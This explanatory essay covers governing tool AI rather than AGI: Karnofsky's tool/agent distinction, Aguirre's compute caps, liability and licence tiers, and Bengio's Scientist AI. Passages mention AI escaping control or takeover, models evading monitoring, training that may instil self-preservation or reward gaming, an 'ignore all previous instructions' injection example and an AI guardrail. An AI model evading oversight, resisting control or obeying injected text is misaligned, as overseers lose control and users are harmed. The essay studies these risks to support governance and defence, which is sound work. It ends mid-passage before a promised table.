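# Governing AI Tools Instead of General AI, and Using AI Tools to Govern

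## What tool AI means and what governing it would involve

Tool AI is artificial intelligence that answers questions, makes predictions or performs limited tasks under human direction, without pursuing goals of its own over many steps. Examples include route planners and programs that mark suspicious shadows on X-rays. An AI agent plans and takes a series of actions with little human involvement. For example, a user might ask one to arrange a trip and leave it to search, choose and pay. Some researchers and campaigners want societies to build AI tools, including very powerful ones, but not artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions of AGI vary, but in this proposal it means AI that combines high capability, generality and autonomy. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across most tasks.

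The proposal involves both engineering and law. Someone has to decide what counts as a tool, check that a product is one, and step in if it stops being one.

### Reporting an answer and acting on it

The best-known version of the distinction between tools and agents dates from 2012. Holden Karnofsky was then helping to run GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and people kept asking it to assess the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky criticised the institute for assuming that an AGI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can change the settings, take another road or ignore the advice, and nothing in the program would lead it to deceive anyone.

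Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent with two short sets of instructions. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a set of data D. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including what A is, what it would probably lead to and which other actions scored well, while an agent executes A. Karnofsky thought that in practically all software of the time, programmers could separate the calculation from the execution and leave the execution out. The tool also takes its data as fixed, though it can report that more data would improve the answer and suggest how to collect them.

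A tool AI in Karnofsky's sense has no aims of its own, so it can be badly wrong but has no motive to deceive. The "oracle" of earlier writing on AI risk might have such a motive, because people usually imagined it as an AI with its own aims, confined and made to answer questions.

This argument may not carry over well to current systems. Karnofsky suggested that the two steps could be separated as an intuition, without high confidence, and the argument suits programs in which a programmer can point to each step in the code. Developers now train their models by adjusting billions of numbers until the system scores well at its task, and nobody can tell from those numbers where calculation ends. The output is easier to monitor because an observer can tell whether a program printed a recommendation or sent a payment. But changing "report" to "execute" may take very little work, and whether tools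 therefore tend to become agents is a separate dispute.

### Capability, generality and autonomy

A regulator would want to know more about a system than whether it acts. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist associated with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, sorts AI by three properties in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Intelligence, or capability, is competence at cognitive tasks; generality is the breadth of tasks a system can handle; and autonomy is independence of action. Each comes in degrees, and AGI is high in all three.

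*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes scales from 0 to 5 for autonomy and for generality. A system at autonomy 0 can act only as its user dictates. At 3 it does most of the work but relies on a person for critical decisions, and at 5 it needs no oversight. A system at generality 1 can do a single task, at 3 it can work in several domains that require different abilities, and at 5 it can do the full range of human cognitive work.

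The table below scores four familiar systems. The scores for the car and the chatbot are Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own, and those for AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's predictor of protein structures, follow from their definitions. The autonomy score for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, is a minimum. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) includes Claude Code, and it only includes products that reach at least level 3 on that scale. The index also classes Claude Code as general because it can do many kinds of work by writing code, even though Anthropic markets it to programmers.

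| System | Capability | Generality | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor (AlphaFold) | Very high at one task | 1 | 1 |
| Self-driving car (Waymo) | High at driving | 2 | 4 |
| Chatbot without tools (ChatGPT-3.5) | Moderate across many tasks | 3 | 2 |
| Coding agent (Claude Code) | High, especially in software | Wide | 3 or more |

The chatbot and the coding agent both run on a language model, but they differ more than that shared basis would suggest. Much of the difference comes from what developers add around the model. Access to a browser or other programs lets it change things, memory lets it continue a plan over time, and longer reasoning helps it get past obstacles without asking anyone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel conclude that a system's profile can change while the underlying model stays the same. This creates a difficulty for any regulator who approved the model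 but not the product.

They also add a property that Aguirre's three leave out, efficacy, which is how much a system can change in its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter. Autonomy alone is a poor guide to danger. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, scores 3 for autonomy, the same as a 2024 version of Claude with access to tools, but its moves affect only a simulated board.

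Writers on tool AI often use "narrow", "non-agentic" and "bounded" as though they meant the same thing. A narrow system handles few tasks. A non-agentic system leaves the acting to people. A bounded system runs inside some fixed limit, such as a short list of permissions, a sealed computer or a ceiling on computation. A self-driving car is narrow, but it acts. A chatbot without tools does not act, but it handles a very wide range of tasks. A coding agent locked in a sealed test machine is bounded for as long as the seal holds, but it is still general and still an agent. A system that meets one or even two of these limits can still be harmful. For example, a narrow program that only makes suggestions can suggest something terrible to a person who wants it. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same essay, Aguirre compares an AGI to a pet tiger and a tool to a chainsaw, which is not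 safe but is not dangerous by nature.

Karnofsky and Aguirre define tool AI differently. Karnofsky's test is whether the system reports the result of its calculation or acts on it. Aguirre's is whether people can reliably control the system, so his tools include some narrow agents. A self-driving car fails Karnofsky's test but might pass Aguirre's. If a statute did not define "tool", courts would have to decide whether the word covered such a car.

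### Why stop short, and where practice stands

Aguirre and others who want to stop short of AGI fear that it would concentrate power, spread the means of mass destruction and eventually escape human control. They think tools can supply most of the benefits. Proponents want to build AGI because they expect it to cure diseases and solve scientific problems. Others doubt that anyone could keep AI development limited to tools. In *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a discussion thread from 2012, several commenters replied that somebody will make agents because they are faster and more useful.

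People who support the tool path often see it as a way to delay AGI. An organiser of the Foresight Institute's scenario of a tool-AI future had the impression that the experts interviewed for it mostly wanted an interim arrangement, with AGI still possible later.

Leading AI models now commonly work as agents, whereas in 2012 Karnofsky could call the tool the default form of software. Of the 30 widely used agents that Staufer and colleagues catalogued at the end of 2025, 24 had come out or gained major agentic features within the previous two years. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes a sharp rise in deployment during 2025, accompanied by rising autonomy, with the momentum continuing into 2026. The change matters for safety because a chatbot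 usually does harm through a person who acts on its output, whereas an agent can break into a website itself. It also matters politically, because a government that chose the tool path now would be asking companies to withdraw or cut back products that their customers already use, rather than asking them not to start building agents, as it would have in 2012.

### The means of regulation

States have long regulated dangerous products, and most proposals for governing AI borrow from that experience. Suppose a company sells two versions of software that calculates how much chlorine a town should add to its drinking water. One version recommends a dose to an operator, while the other opens the valve itself.

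Under licensing, the company may not sell the software until a regulator gives permission. The burden falls on the company before anyone drinks the water. The regulator has to know what the product is for and review it again when the company changes it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want regular reappraisal of AI agents for this reason.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a developer makes to a regulator to show that a system's risk is below a stated level. The developer of a dosing program might argue that a dangerous dose will occur less than once in ten thousand years of operation, and support the figure with test records, the failure rate of the sensors and a valve that physically cannot open past a certain point. Aguirre asks that developers of AI with any autonomy also estimate its probability of failure and justify the estimate. This is manageable for a dosing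 program, because the engineers know its range of behaviour, but much harder for a general model, because its developers cannot list in advance everything it might do.

Liability applies after harm has occurred. If the water poisons people, they can sue the company. Under the ordinary rule of negligence they must show that the company was careless, while under strict liability the company pays for the harm however careful it was. The threat of having to pay gives a company a reason to be careful even where no regulator has looked. It is a weaker threat when victims cannot trace the harm to its source, or when the damage exceeds anything the company could pay, as it would in the catastrophes that worry Aguirre. He would combine strict liability for the most dangerous systems with tiers of regulation according to risk and with safe harbours, which are conditions that move a developer who meets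 them into a lighter regime.

Inspection means that officials check the product, the premises or the records while the system is in use. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that periodic review may be enough for a system that performs one automated task, while a highly autonomous one may need continuous monitoring and a way to override it. Inspectors of agents would have little public information to start from. Staufer and colleagues looked for public safety information on 30 agent products and found none for 135 of 240 entries.

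Rulemaking is the procedure by which an agency proposes, explains and adopts binding rules. If a legislature requires drinking water to be "safe", the agency decides how much chlorine that allows, usually after publishing a draft and considering objections. Rulemaking is slow, and the other instruments depend on it because a licence or an inspection needs a standard to apply. Few such standards for advanced AI have the force of law. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that most efforts to manage the risks of general-purpose AI were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legally required.

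### Counting computation

A binding rule works best when it applies to something countable, and for AI the usual candidate is computation. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic operation on a computer, such as an addition or multiplication. The computation used to train a model is measured in total FLOP. Aguirre put this total at roughly 10^25 to 10^26 for the leading models of early 2025. If every person on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without a break, they would take around a billion years to do that many.

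FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, measures how fast a system runs. Aguirre estimates that the original GPT-4 needed about 560 trillion operations to produce one token (a word or piece of a word), and that about seven tokens a second matches the speed of human thought. Multiplying the two gives roughly 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

A compute cap is a legal limit on the computation used to train or run an AI system. Regulators like the measure because large-scale training needs specialised chips that only a handful of companies make. Its main weakness is that better algorithms get more capability from the same amount of computation, so a fixed cap allows more capable systems over time. Aguirre cites a later model of similar ability to GPT-4 that could run at as little as 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, less than a tenth of the figure for GPT-4. Counting operations also doesn't show whether a system is narrow or whether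 it acts.

### The person in the middle

A tool's safety depends heavily on the person who checks its output, and people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which is called automation bias. An operator who has approved four hundred sensible chlorine doses in a row is likely to approve the next one at a glance. The software still formally counts as a tool because a human makes the final decision, but in practice the operator is just carrying out the software's decisions.

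This is a problem for every definition that relies on a human step. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give lower efficacy scores to systems that can affect the world only through human intermediaries than to systems with the same degree of control over physical objects. The lower score makes sense only if the intermediaries exercise judgement. Karnofsky expected programmers to remove some human checks on a tool's data collection once experience had shown that those steps worked. Removing any one check may be reasonable, but a tool could become an agent this way without anybody deciding that it should. A regulator who wants to count the operator as a safeguard would need to find out how often operators overrule the software and whether they are right when they do.

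### Governing tools and governing with them

In the chlorine example, a company makes the software and the state regulates it. The state can also use AI itself, as when a tax authority uses a model to choose whom to audit or an agency uses one to sort public comments on a draft rule. Governing AI and using AI to govern are easy to confuse, and Aguirre hopes for both, with firm limits on AI and AI tools that help institutions work better.

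Governing AI tools and governing with AI tools require different evidence. Those who govern AI tools need to know whether a limit holds, who checks that the product is what its maker says, and what happens when it changes. An agency that governs with AI tools should be able to show that its decisions are more accurate or quicker than those its officials made before. People affected by those decisions need some way to learn that a machine was involved and to contest the result. The stakes for them are also different, because a family that loses its benefits to a faulty model cannot take its claim to another government, while a customer who distrusts a product can often buy another one. Both kinds of governance are involved when a regulator uses AI to review applications from companies that want to sell AI, and the regulator's own staff are then at risk of automation bias.

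## Anthony Aguirre's proposal to cap general AI and license the tools

Aguirre's March 2025 essay, *Keep the Future Human*, includes draft rules for stopping short of AGI. The rules are in the eighth chapter, "How to not build AGI," and the appendixes contain the definitions and technical detail.

Aguirre would have governments forbid superintelligence, under a rule so clear that nobody could dispute whether a system breaks it. Powerful general AI already exists and has too many grey areas for such a rule, so he would have agencies, auditors and courts manage it. Companies would report the computation they use, governments would cap it, the makers of AGI would face harsh liability, and a licensing system would sort all AI into tiers.

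### Reporting and capping computation

A standards body would first write a method for counting operations. Companies would then report the total for every model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP or run at more than 10^18 FLOP/s. Regulators would at first accept good-faith quarterly estimates, but eventually every model output would carry cryptographic proof of the computation behind it. Aguirre roughly estimates that the speed threshold corresponds to about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 100 of the newer B200s, which would cost about $5 million. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, required similar reports above 10^26 FLOP.

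The caps are a hundred times higher than the reporting thresholds, at 10^27 FLOP in total and 10^20 FLOP/s for running a system. No company had trained a system with that much computation when Aguirre wrote. Security features in the chips would help enforce the caps, which an international agency would later oversee.

A cluster running at the speed cap performs 10^20 operations a second, so it reaches 10^27 operations in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. A company training a model on such a cluster would have to stop at that point.

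The total cap also limits systems after training, because Aguirre counts every computation that could have changed a given output. This includes training, data preparation and the system's own earlier steps, back to the last time a person significantly changed the input. An agent that ran at the speed cap and built each step on the one before, with no human contribution, would use up the whole allowance in 116 days if its training had used none of it, and in 58 days if training had used half. At 10^18 FLOP/s the same agent could continue for about 30 years, so the cap mainly restrains very large or very fast agents.

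The speed cap is generous, at about 25,000 times the speed at which Aguirre estimates the original GPT-4 kept pace with human thought.

An agency would still have to decide what to count when many customers share one cluster. Aguirre's formal definition would treat their conversations separately, since one customer's chat can't change another's answer, but his suggested approximation uses the speed of the whole cluster. A popular chatbot could be well under the cap by the definition and over it by the approximation. The agency would also have to choose a numerical precision, because the same chip can do more FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion thread, puts the difference at about twofold on older chips and 4.4-fold on Nvidia's Rubin.

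### Strict liability and the ways out of it

Regulation is slow. The EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force, and Aguirre doubts there is that much time. He wants legislatures to increase liability first, which they can do without detailed technical standards.

Aguirre would class building or operating AGI, a system that is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence, as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, subject to the strict liability that courts already apply to people who transport explosives or poisons. The liability would be joint and several, so all the companies responsible would be liable and would have to settle among themselves who pays what. This helps a victim who cannot tell whether a model's developer or the company that hosted it was at fault. End users would be exempt. Executives and board members would be personally liable for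 gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases, and judges could order a company to stop.

Aguirre expects that these incentives would lead most companies to put off building AGI until they could make it controllable, but he gives no example of liability stopping an industry from building something it badly wanted to build. Personal liability partly answers the objection that a catastrophe could cost more than any company owns, because an executive who could never pay the damages can still go to prison. But Aguirre writes that liability is ultimately the wrong mechanism for preventing large-scale harm, and he treats it as a stopgap until regulation arrives.

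A developer can avoid strict liability by qualifying for any one of several safe harbours, including those for weak, narrow and passive systems. A system is weak if it performs below the level of a human expert at its intended tasks. It is narrow if its developers designed and trained it for a fixed and quite limited set of tasks. It is passive if it has very little ability, "even under modest modification", to take actions or complete complex tasks without direct human control. A developer can also qualify by showing that the system is provably safe or that the expected harm is negligible. In each case, the developer writes a safety case, and an agency or an auditor credentialed by one approves it.

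The safe harbour for small systems is much easier to claim, because the developer only has to supply credible estimates of the compute used to train and run the system. The safe harbour's threshold can be at most a tenth of the caps, or 10^26 FLOP for training and 10^19 FLOP/s for running.

### Five tiers of licence

The licensing system would come later and cover far more products. Aguirre proposes five tiers, from RT-0 to RT-4. The first four depend on how many of the three properties a system has in strong form, and RT-4 depends on computation. The examples in the table follow from his definitions.

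| Tier | Systems | Duties before training | Duties before deployment | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | None | None | Image classifier less accurate than an expert |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | None | Depend on risk and use; may include an approved safety case | AlphaFold; GPT-4 as a chatbot |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Register with the national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits | Self-driving car; passive chatbot with expert-level ability |
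| RT-3 | Strong in all three | National authority approves a safety and security plan | Approved safety case, plus cybersecurity, controllability, a kill switch that nobody can remove, alignment with human values and robustness to misuse | Coding agent |
| RT-4 | Above either compute cap | Forbidden | Forbidden | Model trained with 2 × 10^27 FLOP |

AlphaFold matches or beats experts at its one task, so Aguirre counts it as strong in intelligence. It is narrow and only makes predictions, so it falls in tier RT-1. Its developer might need a safety case, depending on the use. Counting properties can put a system in the wrong tier, and Aguirre says in a note that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher one even if it is narrow and passive. The tier table has no rule for such cases, so an agency would have to write one.

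A self-driving car is autonomous and narrow. Aguirre doesn't say whether it is also strong in intelligence, but by his definition it is if it drives as well as an expert human. A car that good would be in RT-2, so its maker would have to register before training and pass independent audits, while a car that drives badly would be in RT-1 and face lighter duties. A road-safety agency would want stricter rules for the car that drives badly. Aguirre would keep the existing rules for self-driving cars, so this problem may be harmless in practice.

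A chatbot's tier depends on the model. Aguirre classifies GPT-4 as general but not strongly autonomous or intelligent, which puts it in RT-1. He counts o3, a later OpenAI model trained to reason at length, as strong in intelligence, so a chatbot of that class would be in RT-2. It would stay in RT-2 only while it remained passive, because his definition of strong autonomy includes systems that people can "easily" turn into agents.

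A coding agent belongs in RT-3 if it runs on a model at least as capable as o3. Such an agent acts with little supervision, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* counted Claude Code as general. Its seller could argue that it is a narrow tool for programmers and belongs in RT-2. If that argument failed, the company would need a national authority's approval before training the next version. RT-3 would apply to products already on sale as well as to future AGI.

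The duties before training are also difficult to apply. A developer has to know a system's tier to know whether to ask for approval, but the tier depends on what the finished system can do. Before training starts, the planned amount of computation is one of the few facts available. This may be the best reason for the scheme to keep measuring computation, even though Aguirre calls it a "somewhat blunt tool", a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

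### Capable models below the line for small systems

In December 2026 Anthropic released figures directly relevant to the safe harbour for small systems. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later stages of training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new performance records. backslashN, citing a clarification on Twitter, reports that this total includes reinforcement learning and other later training. The largest models may be exceptions. Nesov guesses in the same thread that one of them, Fable 5.0, took about 3 × 10^26 operations.

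A Claude model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP might therefore count as small. If it powered a coding agent in RT-3 that ran below 10^19 FLOP/s, the agent's developer could avoid strict liability by submitting two estimates, without any safety case. The agent would still be in RT-3, because that tier doesn't depend on computation. But Aguirre wants the liability rules to take effect years before the tiers, and until the tiers took effect, ordinary negligence law would be the main restraint on a system that counts as AGI under his scheme.

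Aguirre's counting rules could change this result. Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a practice called distillation. Aguirre adds the computation used to train the larger model to the smaller model's total. If the smaller model took 5 × 10^25 operations and the larger one 3 × 10^26, the total would be 3.5 × 10^26 and the smaller model would not qualify for the safe harbour. The same applies to synthetic data, which is text that one model writes to train another. Nesov speculates that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 may have learned from a larger Claude model in this way. It is unclear whether Anthropic's figure includes the computation for larger models and synthetic data, as Aguirre's rules would require.

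Taken literally, the rules cover much more than distillation. They include any computation that could have changed the output, and Aguirre wants doubtful cases counted. A model that wrote some of its successor's training code would add its own total to the successor's. So would a model that picked the best of several trial runs, since discarded trials are exempt only if a person judged them. Few models built with much help from AI would therefore keep a low total for long. If five generations of models each took 5 × 10^25 operations and each helped produce the next, the fifth would have a total of at least 2.5 × 10^26, even though no run exceeded 5 × 10^25.

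Companies would have an obvious way round this, because the count restarts when a person makes a "significant change" to the input and Aguirre does not say how much editing is significant. He notes that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published counting guidelines that include less computation than his. The same Claude model could qualify for the safe harbour under the industry's method but not under Aguirre's, so the choice of method might matter more than the threshold.

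Anthropic now argues that a threshold of 10^26 is too high. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a rule relying on this threshold alone could miss capable models, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He added that reliance on it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. California's SB 53, a safety law for large AI developers, uses 10^26. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported in September that the law did not cover a hack involving OpenAI. Since June Anthropic has recommended 10^25, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most rivals because the company believes it trains more efficiently. Aguirre's reporting threshold is already 10^25. His safe harbour could also use 10^25, which meets his requirement of a threshold at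 least ten times below the cap.

### How quickly better algorithms erode the cap

Lowering a threshold once may not be enough. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast the computation needed for a given level of capability is falling. They combined 1,324 test results from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, and then related capability C to training computation F with a simple formula:

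C = k log F + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with more computation, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. Three families of Meta's Llama models, each with a constant training recipe, give an estimate of 0.168 for k. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To keep C constant while b rises by that amount, the natural logarithm of F has to fall by 0.297 / 0.168, or about 1.77, so F falls by a factor of e^1.77, or roughly six.

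If the compute needed for a capability falls sixfold a year, one that first took 10^27 FLOP would take about 5 × 10^24 after three years. That is below the cap, the safe harbour and the threshold at which companies have to report anything. The next table repeats the calculation for other rates.

| Yearly gain | Basis | FLOP needed after three years | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
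| 2.5-fold | Image recognition, cited by Aguirre | 6 × 10^25 | 5.0 years |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 5 × 10^24 | 2.6 years |
| 9-fold | Ho and colleagues, models with the best algorithms for their time | 1 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 20-fold | Ho and colleagues, with k from Llama 3.1 alone | 1 × 10^23 | 1.5 years |

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no gain to fiftyfold a year, mainly because the three Llama families yield different values of k, and they are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result. They also assume that an improvement helps small and large training runs equally, and had too little data to check. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements do little at small scale and much more at large scale. If so, a method that makes a run of 10^27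 FLOP more efficient might not help as much at 5 × 10^24, and the erosion would slow as the required computation fell. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, which appear to need less computation than they do. This suits Aguirre's purpose, because he would count the computation used to train their teacher models too.

The caps also don't limit research that improves algorithms, because they apply to each model and its outputs, not to a company's total computing. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. By Aguirre's conversion, about $50 million worth of B200 chips running at full speed would complete 10^26 operations in 116 days. Real chips fall short of full speed, but the final training run of a typical Claude model can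 still account for only a small part of Anthropic's spending. Much of the rest goes to serving customers, and some goes to experiments. An experiment that a researcher looks at and discards doesn't count toward the caps, even if it taught the company how to train the next model with half the computation.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting this research directly. Companies would disclose how they divide their computing among customers, safety work and research on new capabilities, and an independent auditor would check the figures. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% ceiling on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover and would use it to set up something more durable. Their rule would be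 harder to check than Aguirre's because an auditor would have to know the purpose of a computation as well as its size.

Aguirre anticipated that better algorithms could weaken the caps. He cites the 2.5-fold yearly gain in image recognition and concedes that, if the most capable AI improved as fast, a limit on computation "would not be a useful one for very long". Ho and colleagues estimate a rate more than twice as high. His first reply is that the proposed international agency could lower the caps as algorithms improve, or raise them if it had strong guarantees of safety.

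To keep up, the training cap would have to fall sixfold a year, from 10^27 to about 1.7 × 10^26 after one year and 2.8 × 10^25 after two. If Nesov's guess about Fable 5.0 is right, the first cut would put that model in RT-4, and the agency would have to ban a product with paying customers or exempt it. The cuts would also bring in many more organisations. After three years the cap would be near 5 × 10^24, which about 50 B200 chips, worth some $2.5 million, could reach in 116 days. Aguirre argues that his scheme needs little surveillance because it affects only a handful of large companies, but it would no longer affect so few. He accepts that it would catch smaller and smaller clusters as hardware improves, possibly even single chips.

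His second reply is that governments may later have to replace computation caps with rules based on risk or capability. Caps that last only a few years could still be worthwhile if governments used the time to build the agencies that such rules need. The tiers RT-0 to RT-3 are already based on risk or capability, and lower computing costs do not weaken them. However, they require somebody to measure capability, and researchers disagree about how to do that.

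Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan objects that loss misses what models learn from reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, as Radar Digital reports, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. Anthropic would instead combine tests of the finished model with evidence of whether it can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building new AI. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at the evaluation organisation METR report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow. An agency that switched from measuring computation to measuring capability would therefore replace a number it can audit with one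 that specialists find increasingly hard to produce.

### Judging that a system is passive

The safe harbour for passive systems most closely matches the usual idea of a tool. It would also be among the hardest to administer, because an official who grants it has to predict what other people could do with the product.

Under the rules proposed in Keep the Future Human, the developer would argue that its system is passive, and the agency or a credentialed auditor would decide whether to accept the argument. Consortia of companies, working with non-profits and government agencies, would develop the standards that define terms such as "modest modification", so companies that want the exemption would help to decide what those terms mean. The standards would also guide courts in cases where the developer had not claimed a safe harbour beforehand.

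The test's results depend heavily on what counts as a "modest modification". A programmer could write a short script that passes a text-only chatbot's answers to a web browser and feeds the results back. Most highly capable chatbots will fail the test if that counts as modest. If only changes that need no programming count, almost every chatbot will pass, including some that a hobbyist could turn into an agent in an afternoon.

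An agency could make the test concrete by fixing a budget, for example by giving two engineers a week and $10,000 to turn the chatbot into an agent, and then counting how many long tasks the result can finish. Aguirre doesn't propose anything this specific. A fixed budget would give the developer and the agency the same target, but a failed attempt would only show that those engineers couldn't do it with that year's methods, so the approval would need an expiry date.

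Whether a model counts as passive also depends on how the company releases it. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can modify the model and nobody can recall it. Aguirre would not exempt such models from the safety criteria. He tells assessors to assume that users will remove any safeguard they can, so a chatbot that had only learned to refuse to act would not count as passive. If the model stays on the company's servers, the company can look for customers who run it as an agent and cut them off. The model's passivity then depends partly on this monitoring, so the auditor would have to examine both.

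Few auditors have that kind of access today. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic announced that it planned to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. These evaluators could try the modifications themselves, but the plan is voluntary, whereas Aguirre's auditors would answer to an agency. California is closer to his model. *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*, by de Boer, describes a system for certifying independent AI auditors, with a full registry due by January 2029. If the sixfold estimate holds until then, a given capability will need about a fortieth of the computation it needed in December 2026.

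Even a sound decision could leave it unclear who is liable. Suppose an agency accepts that a chatbot is passive, and a start-up then builds an agent on it that empties people's bank accounts. The agent is strong in all three properties, so the start-up faces strict liability. Joint and several liability is meant to cover everyone responsible for a dangerous product, which might include the chatbot's developer, but the safe harbour is meant to protect that developer. If the safe harbour applies, the victims may have a claim only against a start-up that has no money. If it doesn't, developers have less reason to make their systems passive, since they could lose the protection when someone else modifies their system. Aguirre leaves the question to the standards that companies, non-profits and agencies would write.

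## Scientist AI, a design for a capable system that does not act

A developer who wanted Aguirre's safe harbour for passive systems would need a model that does valuable work without acting. Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, has proposed one called Scientist AI. It would be highly capable and completely general, but would have no goals and would only estimate probabilities.

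*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) traces the dangers of agents to the way companies train them. Training a model to imitate people may give it human drives such as self-preservation, while training it with rewards may lead it to collect them in ways its developers never intended.

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, affordances (what a system is able to do to the world) and goal-directedness (a preference for one outcome over another). A chess program prefers winning to losing, while a classifier trained only to match its data has no preference, though it would acquire one if its developer gave one class twice the weight. They claim that the loss of control they fear requires an AI with all three properties. Removing one should therefore be enough, but as a precaution their design removes the goals and also restricts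 the affordances.

### Weighing explanations

Scientist AI has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. The world model weighs each theory T by how well it fits the data and how briefly it can be stated:

weight of T ∝ P(data | T) × 2^(−length of T in bits)

A theory that takes ten more bits to state starts out 1,024 times less probable, so it has to fit the data much better to catch up. The inference machine then estimates the probability of an answer Y to a question X by averaging over the theories:

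P(Y | X) = sum over all T of P(Y | X, T) × P(T | data)

Suppose people fall ill in the town that is deciding how much chlorine to add to its water. The world model assigns a 70% probability to bacteria in the water and 30% to bad food at a festival. The operator asks whether a higher dose would end the outbreak. The chance that it would is 90% if the water caused the outbreak and 10% if the food did, so the answer is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%. A system that considered only the most likely theory would have answered 90%, and the town might not have inspected the caterer.

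Real questions involve far too many theories to list, so a neural network would approximate the sum. Bengio and colleagues expect it to get closer to the single correct answer as it gets more computation, whereas current models seem to become more prone to deception as they grow. But this convergence is guaranteed only as computation approaches infinity. With finite computation the network can miss a good theory, and the researchers concede that nobody could be sure it had found them all.

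The training data also differ from a chatbot's. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build the system, says developers would record direct measurements, the output of executed code and proven mathematics as facts. They would record everything else as a claim, along with who made it and where. If a web page contains the words "ignore all previous instructions", the system learns only that someone wrote them. LawZero expects this to defeat many familiar tricks for misusing chatbots, but says it needs more study. The method depends heavily on sorting the data correctly. A faked laboratory result recorded as a fact would mislead the system more than the same result recorded as a claim, because the system would be less likely to treat it as false.

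A system that only predicts could still influence events. If it announces that a bank will probably fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make it fail, but they may leave their money there if it announces that the bank is sound. Either forecast could come true, so a system rewarded for accuracy might come to favour whichever outcome was easier to bring about. LawZero's remedy is a rule called consequence invariance, under which the consequences of an answer cannot affect training, and the system learns only from a fixed set of data.

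Users can also ask what would happen in a hypothetical world where nobody sees the answer. This removes the incentive to manipulate but makes the answer less useful, because the depositors want to know what will happen after everyone has read the forecast.

### A research aid and a guardrail

Bengio and colleagues want scientists to use the system to choose experiments. It would look for experiments whose results are likely to distinguish between the competing theories, and people would run those experiments and add the results to the data. A narrower model, trained on the output of the general one, might be enough for many projects.

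The other main use is as a guardrail that checks what another AI is about to do. The world model lists plausible readings of a safety rule, and the inference machine estimates the chance that the proposed action breaks at least one of them. If that chance exceeds a threshold, the guardrail blocks the action. This lets the guardrail handle vague rules. For example, if the rule is "do not endanger the water supply" and an agent proposes to stop chlorination for an hour of maintenance, the action would break the rule under some readings but not others.

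Scientist AI would apply a similar check to its own answers. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The system internally estimates a 55% chance that it would. It then estimates the chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, and compares that with the chance of the same harm if it withheld the figure. Releasing the figure carries a 30% risk of harm, so the system withholds it.

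A risk of 30% is an easy case. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 10,000 and agents take a million actions, each with a risk just under that. The expected number of harms is about 1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100. The table shows the same calculation for stricter thresholds.

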